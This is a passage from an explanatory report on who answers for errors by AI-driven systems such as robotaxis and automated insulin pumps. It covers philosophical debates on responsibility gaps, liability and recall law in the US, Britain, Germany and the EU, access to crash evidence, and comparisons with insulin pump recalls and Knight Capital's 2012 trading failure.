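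According to a 2015 news report cited by De Jong, Volvo, Google and Mercedes declared in advance that they would accept responsibility for collisions involving their self-driving cars. When one of Google's cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." Nyholm reports that after a fatal crash that May, Tesla said a customer using its Autopilot was "always in control and responsible". A voluntary promise depends on the company's willingness to keep it, unless the law also holds the company responsible.

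In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also denies there is a gap, describing moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. The disagreement with Matthias may therefore have little to do with technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the dispute corresponds to older debates in the theory of responsibility. A later declaration cannot change who is responsible if the facts at the moment of the crash settle the matter, but it can if people partly work out responsibility by asking for and giving explanations.

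Kiener's view seems convincing for the board, but less so for a tester who wrote one of several hundred tests. The parents have an obvious reason to want to hear from the lorry driver, because he was at the wheel, but the cyclist may have little interest in hearing from the tester.

### Which kind of responsibility is missing?

Much of the disagreement comes from writers using "responsibility" to mean different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility, and a gap can arise in each.

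| Form | What it involves | The cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Nobody may be culpable if the tests were as good as they could reasonably be |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to others | The engineers can explain the reward and the tests, but perhaps not why the model edged out at that moment |
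| Public accountability | The duty of public officials to explain their conduct to a public forum | The regulator must explain why it permitted the fleet, but may depend on the company's own evidence |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals beforehand | Perhaps nobody thought it was their job to compare simulated cyclists with real ones |

Matthias's argument is about culpability, while Kiener's reply is about something closer to moral accountability. Both could be right about the cyclist, because several people may owe her an explanation even if none of them deserves blame.

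Victims could have a moral right to compensation even when nobody is at fault, because people can agree to share the cost. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) says that treating such harms as mere misfortunes seems to imply that victims have no such right. But in a proposal Nyholm describes, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that all users of automated cars should pay through compulsory insurance or a tax, because every user imposes a similar risk and only luck determines whose car hurts someone.

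If the cyclist gets an explanation and compensation, it may seem unimportant that nobody is to blame. Kiener cites Königs among the philosophers who think responsibility gaps may not be a problem at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Society could accept AI on the same terms, provided that the risk of failure is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

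Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. If engineers set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they met it, while an informed outsider would disagree. The same problem weakens the company's claim that the release passed every test, since the company chose the tests. They add that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Recalls, lost permits and compensation also give an incentive, but they fall mainly on the company, and an engineer who ignored a warning may hardly notice them.

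#### The retribution gap

Many people want someone to be punished for a serious injury, whether or not anyone deserves it. If a robot causes the injury, it is not a suitable target because it has no mind to blame, and the people behind it may not have done enough wrong to deserve the punishment others want. Danaher (2016), whose argument de Jong sets out, calls this a retribution gap.

One remedy would be to announce in advance that senior managers will answer for whatever their machines do, as military commanders may answer for their troops. Danaher objects that the punishment might be more than the managers deserve, that the threat might discourage useful technology, and that it may be hard to identify a commander when several loosely connected companies build the system. De Jong adds that sharing the blame among everyone involved may not help, because the small shares may not add up to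 what people think the harm deserves.

The wish to punish is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment, so a retribution gap doesn't prove that Matthias is right. It can still do damage, because people may look for a scapegoat, and the person nearest the machine, such as a safety driver, is easy to find. Authorities may also punish something easier to prove than the original error, as they did when they fined Cruise for its crash reports.

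### Meaningful human control

Some writers want to prevent responsibility gaps by design. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes the view of campaigners that weapons without such control create an "accountability vacuum". The most developed version, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), doesn't require a person to approve each action. It sets two conditions for the whole system of machines, people and organisations:

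- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and can't do. That person also knows that they may have to answer for its behaviour, and is able to fulfil that role.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to the Uber crash in Tempe. The car's behaviour reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished technology on public roads, which Arizona's authorities had allowed because they wanted to attract technology companies. Uber and the authorities therefore share some responsibility with the safety driver. Tracing is meant to avoid both blaming someone who had no fair chance to prevent a harm and holding no one responsible.

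A driverless car can meet both conditions, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of one on a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that a system can meet them if it reprograms itself in ways that nobody can show to reflect human reasons. A robotaxi on city streets falls between these cases, and a company could bring it closer to the dedicated-lane car by narrowing the circumstances in which it drives.

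Verifying that a fleet meets these conditions is hard. Tracking depends on how the cars would behave in situations that haven't arisen yet, and tests cover only some of them. In the constructed case, everyone wanted the cars to protect cyclists and the tests indicated that they did, so until the day of the collision the company would have reported that its cars met the tracking condition. The condition also doesn't specify how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's wish to arrive sooner, so two inspectors could disagree even about a car whose behaviour they fully understood.

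Himmelreich's test of control is easier to apply than tracing, because the company's records show whether the board approved the release. But a board could pass that test without understanding the cars at all, which tracing is supposed to rule out.

A company can always satisfy tracing on paper by naming a responsible executive, but it is harder to find out whether that executive understands the system. Before each release, a regulator could ask board members which failures they think the tests are most likely to miss, and later compare their answers with what went wrong. A board that had named unrealistic simulated cyclists would have shown some understanding of the system, but it would also have had a much weaker excuse for the broken leg, because it had foreseen the problem.

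## Who is legally answerable for a driverless system's errors, and who holds the evidence?

The cyclist with the broken leg can claim compensation without settling who deserves blame. The law where she fell determines what she has to prove and against whom.

| Law | Who pays her | What she has to prove | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | A defect in the car, or carelessness | In force |
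| Great Britain | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Partly in force |
| Germany | The car's keeper and its insurer | That the car's operation caused the injury | In force since 2021 for driverless cars |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury | New rules start on 9 December 2026 |

A robotaxi company would probably pay in all four cases, directly or through its insurance. But the cyclist would find it much harder to make her case in California and under EU product liability law, because the company holds most of the evidence about defects. In Germany she could use either of the last two routes.

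### Suing a company in the United States

No federal statute settles who pays when a driverless car injures someone, so the cyclist would sue under state law. In a product liability claim, she would have to prove the car was defective. To decide whether a design is defective, many courts compare it with a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost. The previous software release, which made the car wait behind parked vans, is an obvious alternative. The company could reply that the old release had other dangerous faults.

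In a negligence claim, the cyclist has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example that the company never compared its simulated cyclists with real ones. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler approach. A court would compare the car's driving with that of a careful human and, if it was worse, hold the company responsible as though it had been the driver. The cyclist could then rely on video and witnesses, as in any other traffic case, and wouldn't need an expert on neural networks.

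California tries to ensure that companies can compensate people injured by their driverless cars. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must show through insurance, a bond or self-insurance that it can pay court judgments for such injuries. State law sets the amount at $5 million.

### Benavides v. Tesla

When a person is still driving, a jury can divide the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked SUV.

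In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending.

Several outside parties have filed briefs in the appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief from business groups, which object to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash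 verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million compensation, which would be about $128 million.

A robotaxi company could not assign 67% of the blame to a driver, as in the Tesla case, though it could still blame a pedestrian or another motorist. The plaintiffs' argument that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system applies more directly to robotaxis. Robotaxi companies also choose the conditions in which their cars operate, and a court could find fault with that choice even if the software worked as intended.

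### Recalls when the maker owns every car

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, and repair the defect free of charge. It has five working days to file with NHTSA after it determines that the defect exists. Congress designed this system for privately owned cars, whose owners have to learn about a defect before they can get it repaired.

Much of the recall procedure is pointless when the company owns the whole fleet. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging one of Waymo's recalls, includes the standard instruction to submit a draft of the owner notification letter at least five days before mailing it, even though Waymo is the owner. All the affected cars had received an interim update by 20 April, 11 days before Waymo filed its report.

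Repairing the cars before filing is legal and usually desirable, since leaving a known fault in place is more dangerous than filing late. The filing is still useful because it creates a public record of the defect and requires Waymo to follow up. Waymo must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, and amend the filing when it has a final remedy. NHTSA can also investigate whether the remedy works, as it is now doing for the school bus remedy.

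A company that changed its software without filing would avoid all this. The duty to file depends on whether the fault is a safety defect, and the company is usually the first to judge that. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall only after it learns about the fault.

A recall does not automatically take cars off the road. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. California's DMV imposed the November ban on Waymo's autonomous vehicles on state freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

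### Federal crash reports

Companies must also report certain crashes, whether or not they suspect a defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current duties, which apply to 106 named companies. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

A company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or the car collides with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its car struck something. An allegation triggers the duty to report, so a company can't wait until it has verified the facts. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems.

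The duty covers only crashes, which NHTSA defines as physical impacts between a vehicle and another road user or property. The definition also covers a car that contributes to another vehicle's impact without touching anything itself. If the cyclist swerved and fell without hitting the car, it is unclear whether the duty would cover her injury.

In 2026, NHTSA rejected suggestions that companies report near misses and total mileage, and that their reports be independently verified. It said that the reporting system is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. The International Transport Forum, however, recommends that authorities collect mileage alongside incident data, and suggests that near misses may be relevant too.

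That answer is reasonable for a defect that one striking crash can reveal, but less convincing for a software release that makes minor crashes slightly more common, because a rise in reports could mean that the fleet drove further. California's new rules do require companies to report mileage, along with hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars, according to the California DMV.

NHTSA plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation. Federal officials are also preparing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That work is at an early stage, and NHTSA intends to start by seeking public comment on how to assess these cars.

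### Traffic offences without a driver

The notices that California police can now give to driverless car companies carry no set fine. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who thinks the car's driving endangered someone can mark the notice for priority review, which gives the company 24 hours instead of 72 to pass it on. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit or face restrictions, but the memo attaches no such consequence to the violation itself.

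Governor Newsom signed a newer law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 under the law if its driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during San Francisco's power cut suggests that such cases are realistic, but most obstructions end sooner and would bring no penalty under this rule.

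### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) builds the absence of a human check into its definition of self-driving. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to do this safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The Act divides a human driver's responsibilities among three parties:

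- **The authorised self-driving entity** has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its name.
- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person who could take control but isn't doing so. UK Parliament gave this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions.

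If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, it must allow enough time and stay safe if the person doesn't respond. A safety driver such as Vasquez in the Tempe crash would not have had a user-in-charge's immunity, because her job was to monitor an experimental car.

The government can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction by a vehicle, or temporarily while investigating a suspected one. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a suspension can stop a whole fleet that shares the same fault. The power is discretionary and the test requires only an "acceptably low risk" of infractions, so one illegal pass of a school bus would permit a suspension but not require it.

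The Act also makes it an offence for the entity to withhold safety information or give false information, and a nominated individual in the company can be liable too. In Britain, a case like Cruise's could therefore lead to the prosecution of a person as well as a company.

An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the dispute over software is between two companies that can afford experts. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will also be able to order a regulated company to put right a loss, or even "annoyance", caused by a breach of its duties.

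Many provisions of Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act are not yet in force (JD Supra, *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*). The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, except those on civil sanctions and some procedural matters (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). Simmons & Simmons expects the detailed regulations during 2026 and 2027 (*Liability to Licensing*, 2026), and the government aims for deployment by 2027 (Highways News, *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*).

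### Germany's technical supervisor and the UN rules

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it can't continue on its own. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously. A human therefore validates only a few unusual decisions, much as in Waymo's remote assistance, except that German law requires the vehicle to check an approved manoeuvre and not perform it if it would endanger people.

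In Germany, compensation for injuries comes mainly from the car's keeper, usually its owner, rather than from the technical supervisor. The law has long made keepers liable for injuries that a car's operation causes, even if nobody was careless. The same rule applies when software drives, but the limit for deaths and injuries doubles to €10 million per accident. A cyclist injured in Germany could therefore be compensated without anyone establishing why the car edged out.

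The UN rules cover vehicle approval and leave liability to national law. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The software version in use at each event must also be identifiable. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader text on automated driving systems, which adds a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on how vehicles perform in use. Such regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

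### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old rules covered products only up to 8 December, so neither covered products from 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

The directive, which member states must write into national law, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Software now counts as a product. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sells its cars.

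The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" when deciding whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. This wording should cover a fleet whose cars don't learn by themselves and change only through software releases, since a release can add features.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product entered the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was under their control. The company in the cyclist's case couldn't argue that the car was safe when it first went into service.

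It could still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defence looks weak here, because comparing simulated cyclists with real ones would probably have exposed the problem. It would be stronger for an unforeseeable error, but the directive allows countries to abolish the defence.

The cyclist has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but a court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

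- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
- She shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.
- Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The last one seems most useful to her, because she could use video and expert evidence to show that the car probably drove unsafely, without having to explain what happened inside the network. Courts still have to decide how much difficulty is "excessive".

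A car that entered service before 9 December 2026 probably stays under the old rules even if it receives a faulty software update in 2027. The new rules may apply if the update is a "substantial modification", which usually means a change that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that makes the car more dangerous. Companies that planned for regular updates from the start may therefore find it easier to keep older cars under the old rules.

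### Why the AI Act reaches cars only indirectly

The EU's AI Act has rules that seem to fit closed-loop systems closely. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and its use, so the article does not generally require human approval of every decision. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

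Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors. If a system continues to learn in use, its developer must also reduce the risk of a feedback loop in which biased outputs become inputs for its future operation. But a company could argue that cars updated only through software releases do not "continue to learn".

Neither article applies directly to cars that need approval under EU vehicle law. The AI Act instead obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under that law, so the effect on cars will depend on what the Commission writes and when. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

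### What the car records, and who can see it

California requires driverless cars to record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The recording might show that the car detected the cyclist and edged out anyway, but it could not show that the latest release had made this behaviour more common or that simulation had failed to reveal the danger. If the cyclist fell without a collision, the rule might not require the company to keep the recording.

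| Evidence | Who holds it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data from before the crash | The company | Investigators and courts that demand it |
| Federal crash report | The company and NHTSA | The public, apart from redacted parts |
| Training records, simulator tests and reasons for the release | The company | Regulators and courts that demand them |
| Remote assistance logs | The company | Regulators and courts that demand them |

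A 2015 federal law makes the data in a car's standard crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. This protects private motorists from insurers and police who want to read the data without permission. When the car is a robotaxi, however, the data belongs to the company that an injured person may want to sue.

In *Benavides*, Tesla had said it could not find a key set of Autopilot data from the crash, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The plaintiffs could examine the computer because it was still available six years after the crash. A robotaxi company keeps both the car and the servers, so plaintiffs would have to seek such data from the company.

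Companies can also withhold parts of their federal crash reports from the public. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) lists three fields that companies can claim as confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need these fields to notice that one version had caused several similar crashes.

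Limited public access to crash records is also an issue for cars with drivers. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised questions about how much the public can learn from redacted records. NHTSA responds to such criticism by saying that it sees the full reports and that federal law prevents it from publishing trade secrets.

A detailed account of a crash could conceivably help a competitor, but a software version number reveals very little. NHTSA could replace each version number with a random code, so outsiders would know which crashes involved the same software without learning anything about how it works.

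### Proving a defect in software that no longer runs

By the time the cyclist's case reaches court, the company will have replaced the faulty release many times. Her experts would need to:

1. Establish which version the car was running.
2. Obtain a working copy of that version and the full sensor data.
3. Run the old version on the data and check that it makes the same decision.
4. Run the previous and later releases on the same data to see whether they would have waited.

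Replaying recorded data is a poor test of how a new model would drive, but it works much better for comparing software versions on a single decision. The old version made the recorded decisions, so it should repeat them. For the other releases, the replay only has to show whether they would have edged out at the same moment.

All four steps depend on the company. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant evidence, and a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit. A company should clearly expect one after a serious injury, but months may pass before anyone complains about a minor one. Regulators could require companies to archive every release and its test results for as long as people can sue, which is generally up to ten years under the EU directive. Storing the software would be cheap compared with running the fleet, though keeping it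 working on old hardware would take more effort.

Even if an injured person can show that the next software release fixed the fault, a court may exclude that evidence. US federal courts generally don't allow later repairs to be used as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. California's state courts have allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases since 1974. Under the EU's product liability directive, a better update alone does not prove that the earlier version was defective, but the court must take any recall into account.

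### Strict liability or existing law?

Strict liability means a company pays even if it was not careless. Product liability is already strict in the EU and, for some defects, in the US, but the injured person still has to prove a defect. The main dispute is whether a driverless car company should pay for injuries its cars cause even if nobody proves a defect.

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes something close to this. Once highly automated vehicles were common enough, manufacturers would pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, and this would replace ordinary lawsuits against them. Such a rule fits a closed-loop system well. If injured people can't prove most software errors, a company that pays only for proven ones has too little reason to prevent the rest. Having to pay for all of them would give it a financial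 reason to find errors that no outsider could detect.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld argued that existing US law can handle most of these cases. Courts can already infer a defect when a product plainly malfunctions, and they can judge a working system by how well the company tested it and warned people about the remaining risk. One advantage is that a company doesn't have to pay for a crash that no reasonable design would have prevented. But the approach relies on test results that the company produces and may not publish.

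Critics of strict liability also worry that it would discourage a technology that seems to prevent many injuries. If Waymo paid a hypothetical average of $200,000 for every injury crash, its rate of about 0.67 such crashes per million miles would mean a cost of about 13 cents a mile. Even with that average, the actual cost would probably be lower, because other drivers cause some of the crashes and their insurers would pay. One verdict the size of *Benavides* would cost more than a dollar for every mile Waymo's fleet drives in a year, so a company might prefer strict liability if it came with limits on punitive damages.

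The objection that strict liability is unfair to robotaxi companies has more force in the US. If a human driver pays for a crash only when careless but a robotaxi company pays regardless of fault, the law makes the robotaxi relatively more expensive even when it is safer. Germany avoids this problem because a car's keeper is strictly liable whether a person or a computer drives.

Strict liability would also leave disputes about causation unresolved. When a human driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi is involved in the crash but may have done nothing wrong. If it had braked for a shadow, the injured person would still need the sensor data to prove that. The cyclist's case is easier because a street camera could show the car edging out in front of her.

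For injuries like hers, the British and German approach seems better than requiring proof of a defect. The injured person is paid first, and the technical argument is left to companies and insurers, who have the money and expertise to pursue it. But an insurer owned by the robotaxi company, or a company that insures itself, has no reason to investigate in public. Regulators would still need crash reports and access to old software releases to find out whether the same error could happen again. They would also have to deal with errors that injure nobody, such as a car illegally passing a school bus, because these don't lead to injury claims.

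## Do insulin pumps and trading systems show the same problems?

Driverless cars act without a person validating each decision, and they also run on software that learns, so their record alone can't show which of the two causes a given problem. Insulin pumps and trading programs help to separate these causes. Both make routine decisions without a person approving each one, but the pumps learn about one patient at most, and the trading system that lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 used software that did not learn.

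### How an automated insulin pump works

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise over hours, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much makes glucose fall, and a severe low can cause unconsciousness. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it.

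One such algorithm is Control-IQ+, from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care. It adjusts the dose every five minutes, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*. It starts to reduce the steady background dose when it predicts that glucose will be at or below the target range in 30 minutes, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance documents republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

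If the pump predicts a glucose level above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it calculates the extra dose that should bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of it, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the prediction is 230. Ignoring insulin still active from earlier doses, the full correction would be (230 − 110)/40 = 3 units, so the pump gives 1.8. If the prediction was too high, the patient gets less unneeded insulin than the full correction would have delivered.

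Patients still make some decisions. DBLG2, a phone app from the French company Diabeloop, recommends a dose for each meal, but the patient must confirm it. Avital and colleagues describe three designs for intravenous fluids, and DBLG2 resembles two of them. It uses full automation for background insulin and something close to provider-in-loop for meals, with the patient as the provider.

### Learning about one patient

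The FDA cleared the DBLG2 app in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). Its self-learning module uses a patient's glucose and dosing history to adjust the dosing parameters for meals, corrections and background insulin. According to the FDA, the iLet, an automated pump, starts from body weight alone and then adapts.

A history like this has the same weakness as a robotaxi fleet's records, because it shows only what happened under the doses the system chose. If a patient keeps eating biscuits to prevent low glucose and doesn't enter them in the app, the record shows normal glucose, and the module could treat doses that are too high as correct. DBLG2 does account for any carbohydrates the patient confirms having eaten.

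The learning module operates within several fixed limits. The patient's target must be between 100 and 130 mg/dL, an alarm sounds below 55, and the pump returns to a preset background dose if the app loses contact with the sensor. The FDA's summary doesn't state how far the module can change the dosing parameters themselves.

In *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter arrangement for heart devices. The learned part proposes an action, and a separate supervisor with fixed rules blocks anything outside approved limits. Their best evidence for such limits comes from implanted defibrillators that don't learn. These devices can't wait for a doctor's approval, but in a trial with 1,500 patients, doctors set some of them to wait longer before acting, or to act only on faster heart rates. The share of patients who received inappropriate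 treatment fell from 20% to about 4%, and the death rate with the higher heart-rate setting was less than half that with conventional settings.

### What a trial can and can't show

Automated dosing works well on average. In a 13-week trial described in another clearance document from Innolitics, 215 adults with type 2 diabetes used Control-IQ+ and 104 kept taking insulin their usual way. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with Control-IQ+ and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 48% to 64% with Control-IQ+ and from 51% to 52% without it.

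A trial of this size provides little evidence about rare faults. If a software fault seriously harmed one user in 1,000 over 13 weeks, there would be an 81% chance that none of the 215 users would be harmed.

In an earlier six-month trial of the original Control-IQ, users spent 71% of the time with their glucose in the target range, against 59% in the comparison group, but one user developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed, according to Innolitics. When an infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, fails, the algorithm can detect rising glucose and order more insulin, but that insulin may not reach the body.

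### Faults in the pumps

In February 2025 Tandem recalled version 7.9 of its pump software. When the pump temporarily lost contact with the sensor, the software estimated glucose levels during the gap. If the level was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the trend and could deliver too much or too little insulin. This could happen even when the sensor was working perfectly. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists a software design change as the cause, so this was a regression, like Waymo's school bus fault.

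The recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps and, according to RegDataLab, 63 of Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps. Tandem phoned the users and told them to switch off Control-IQ+ and let the pump deliver their preset doses. In August 2025 Tandem recalled two later software versions, 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1, because they could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with one type of sensor, according to itsrecalled's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology*.

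Software that doesn't calculate doses can also cause a fault. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a 2024 fault in a version of Tandem's phone app. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA says Tandem's first repair may not have ended the problem. The company released another version on 20 August.

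The latest recall involves far more injuries. Some Mobi pumps detect a blockage that isn't there and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledges an alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

Stopping makes sense when an insulin pump is really blocked, but after a false alarm it deprives the patient of insulin, possibly for hours if the patient sleeps through the alarm. Waiting caused similar trouble for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

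### Approving changes before they happen

A maker of medical devices normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That fits poorly with software that its maker wants to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes three parts:

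- **Description of modifications:** what the maker intends to change, and whether the change will be automatic or manual, and the same for every device or different for each.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the change, with pass marks set beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, including its effects on other changes and on the rest of the device.

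The maker can then release a change without returning to the FDA if the plan lists it and it passes the agreed tests. In the FDA's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and the plan allows retraining to make it faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. Under this plan, the maker can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but not a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't include that change.

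Predetermined change control plans are optional, and the FDA ties each one to a specific device version. They can also cover "continuous learning", in which the software changes itself, according to the National Law Review. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests that makers set limits on how much the software can change. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

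Insulin systems do have such plans, but the only one whose contents are public is limited to labelling. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows an authorised plan for Control-IQ+ in May 2025, which allows the instructions to list another insulin once the FDA has cleared a compatible pump. The database lists no authorised plan for the next Control-IQ+ clearance, in April 2026. DBLG2 also has a plan, but its public summary doesn't describe what the plan covers. No public evidence shows that any pump maker has advance permission to retrain a dosing algorithm.

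A similar plan for robotaxis would move part of each release decision from the company's safety board to a regulator. It might have helped with the school bus fault, because Waymo would have had to assess how its new predictions affected older features. But the faulty release would still have passed if nobody had thought of school buses when writing the tests.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split a customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

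| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
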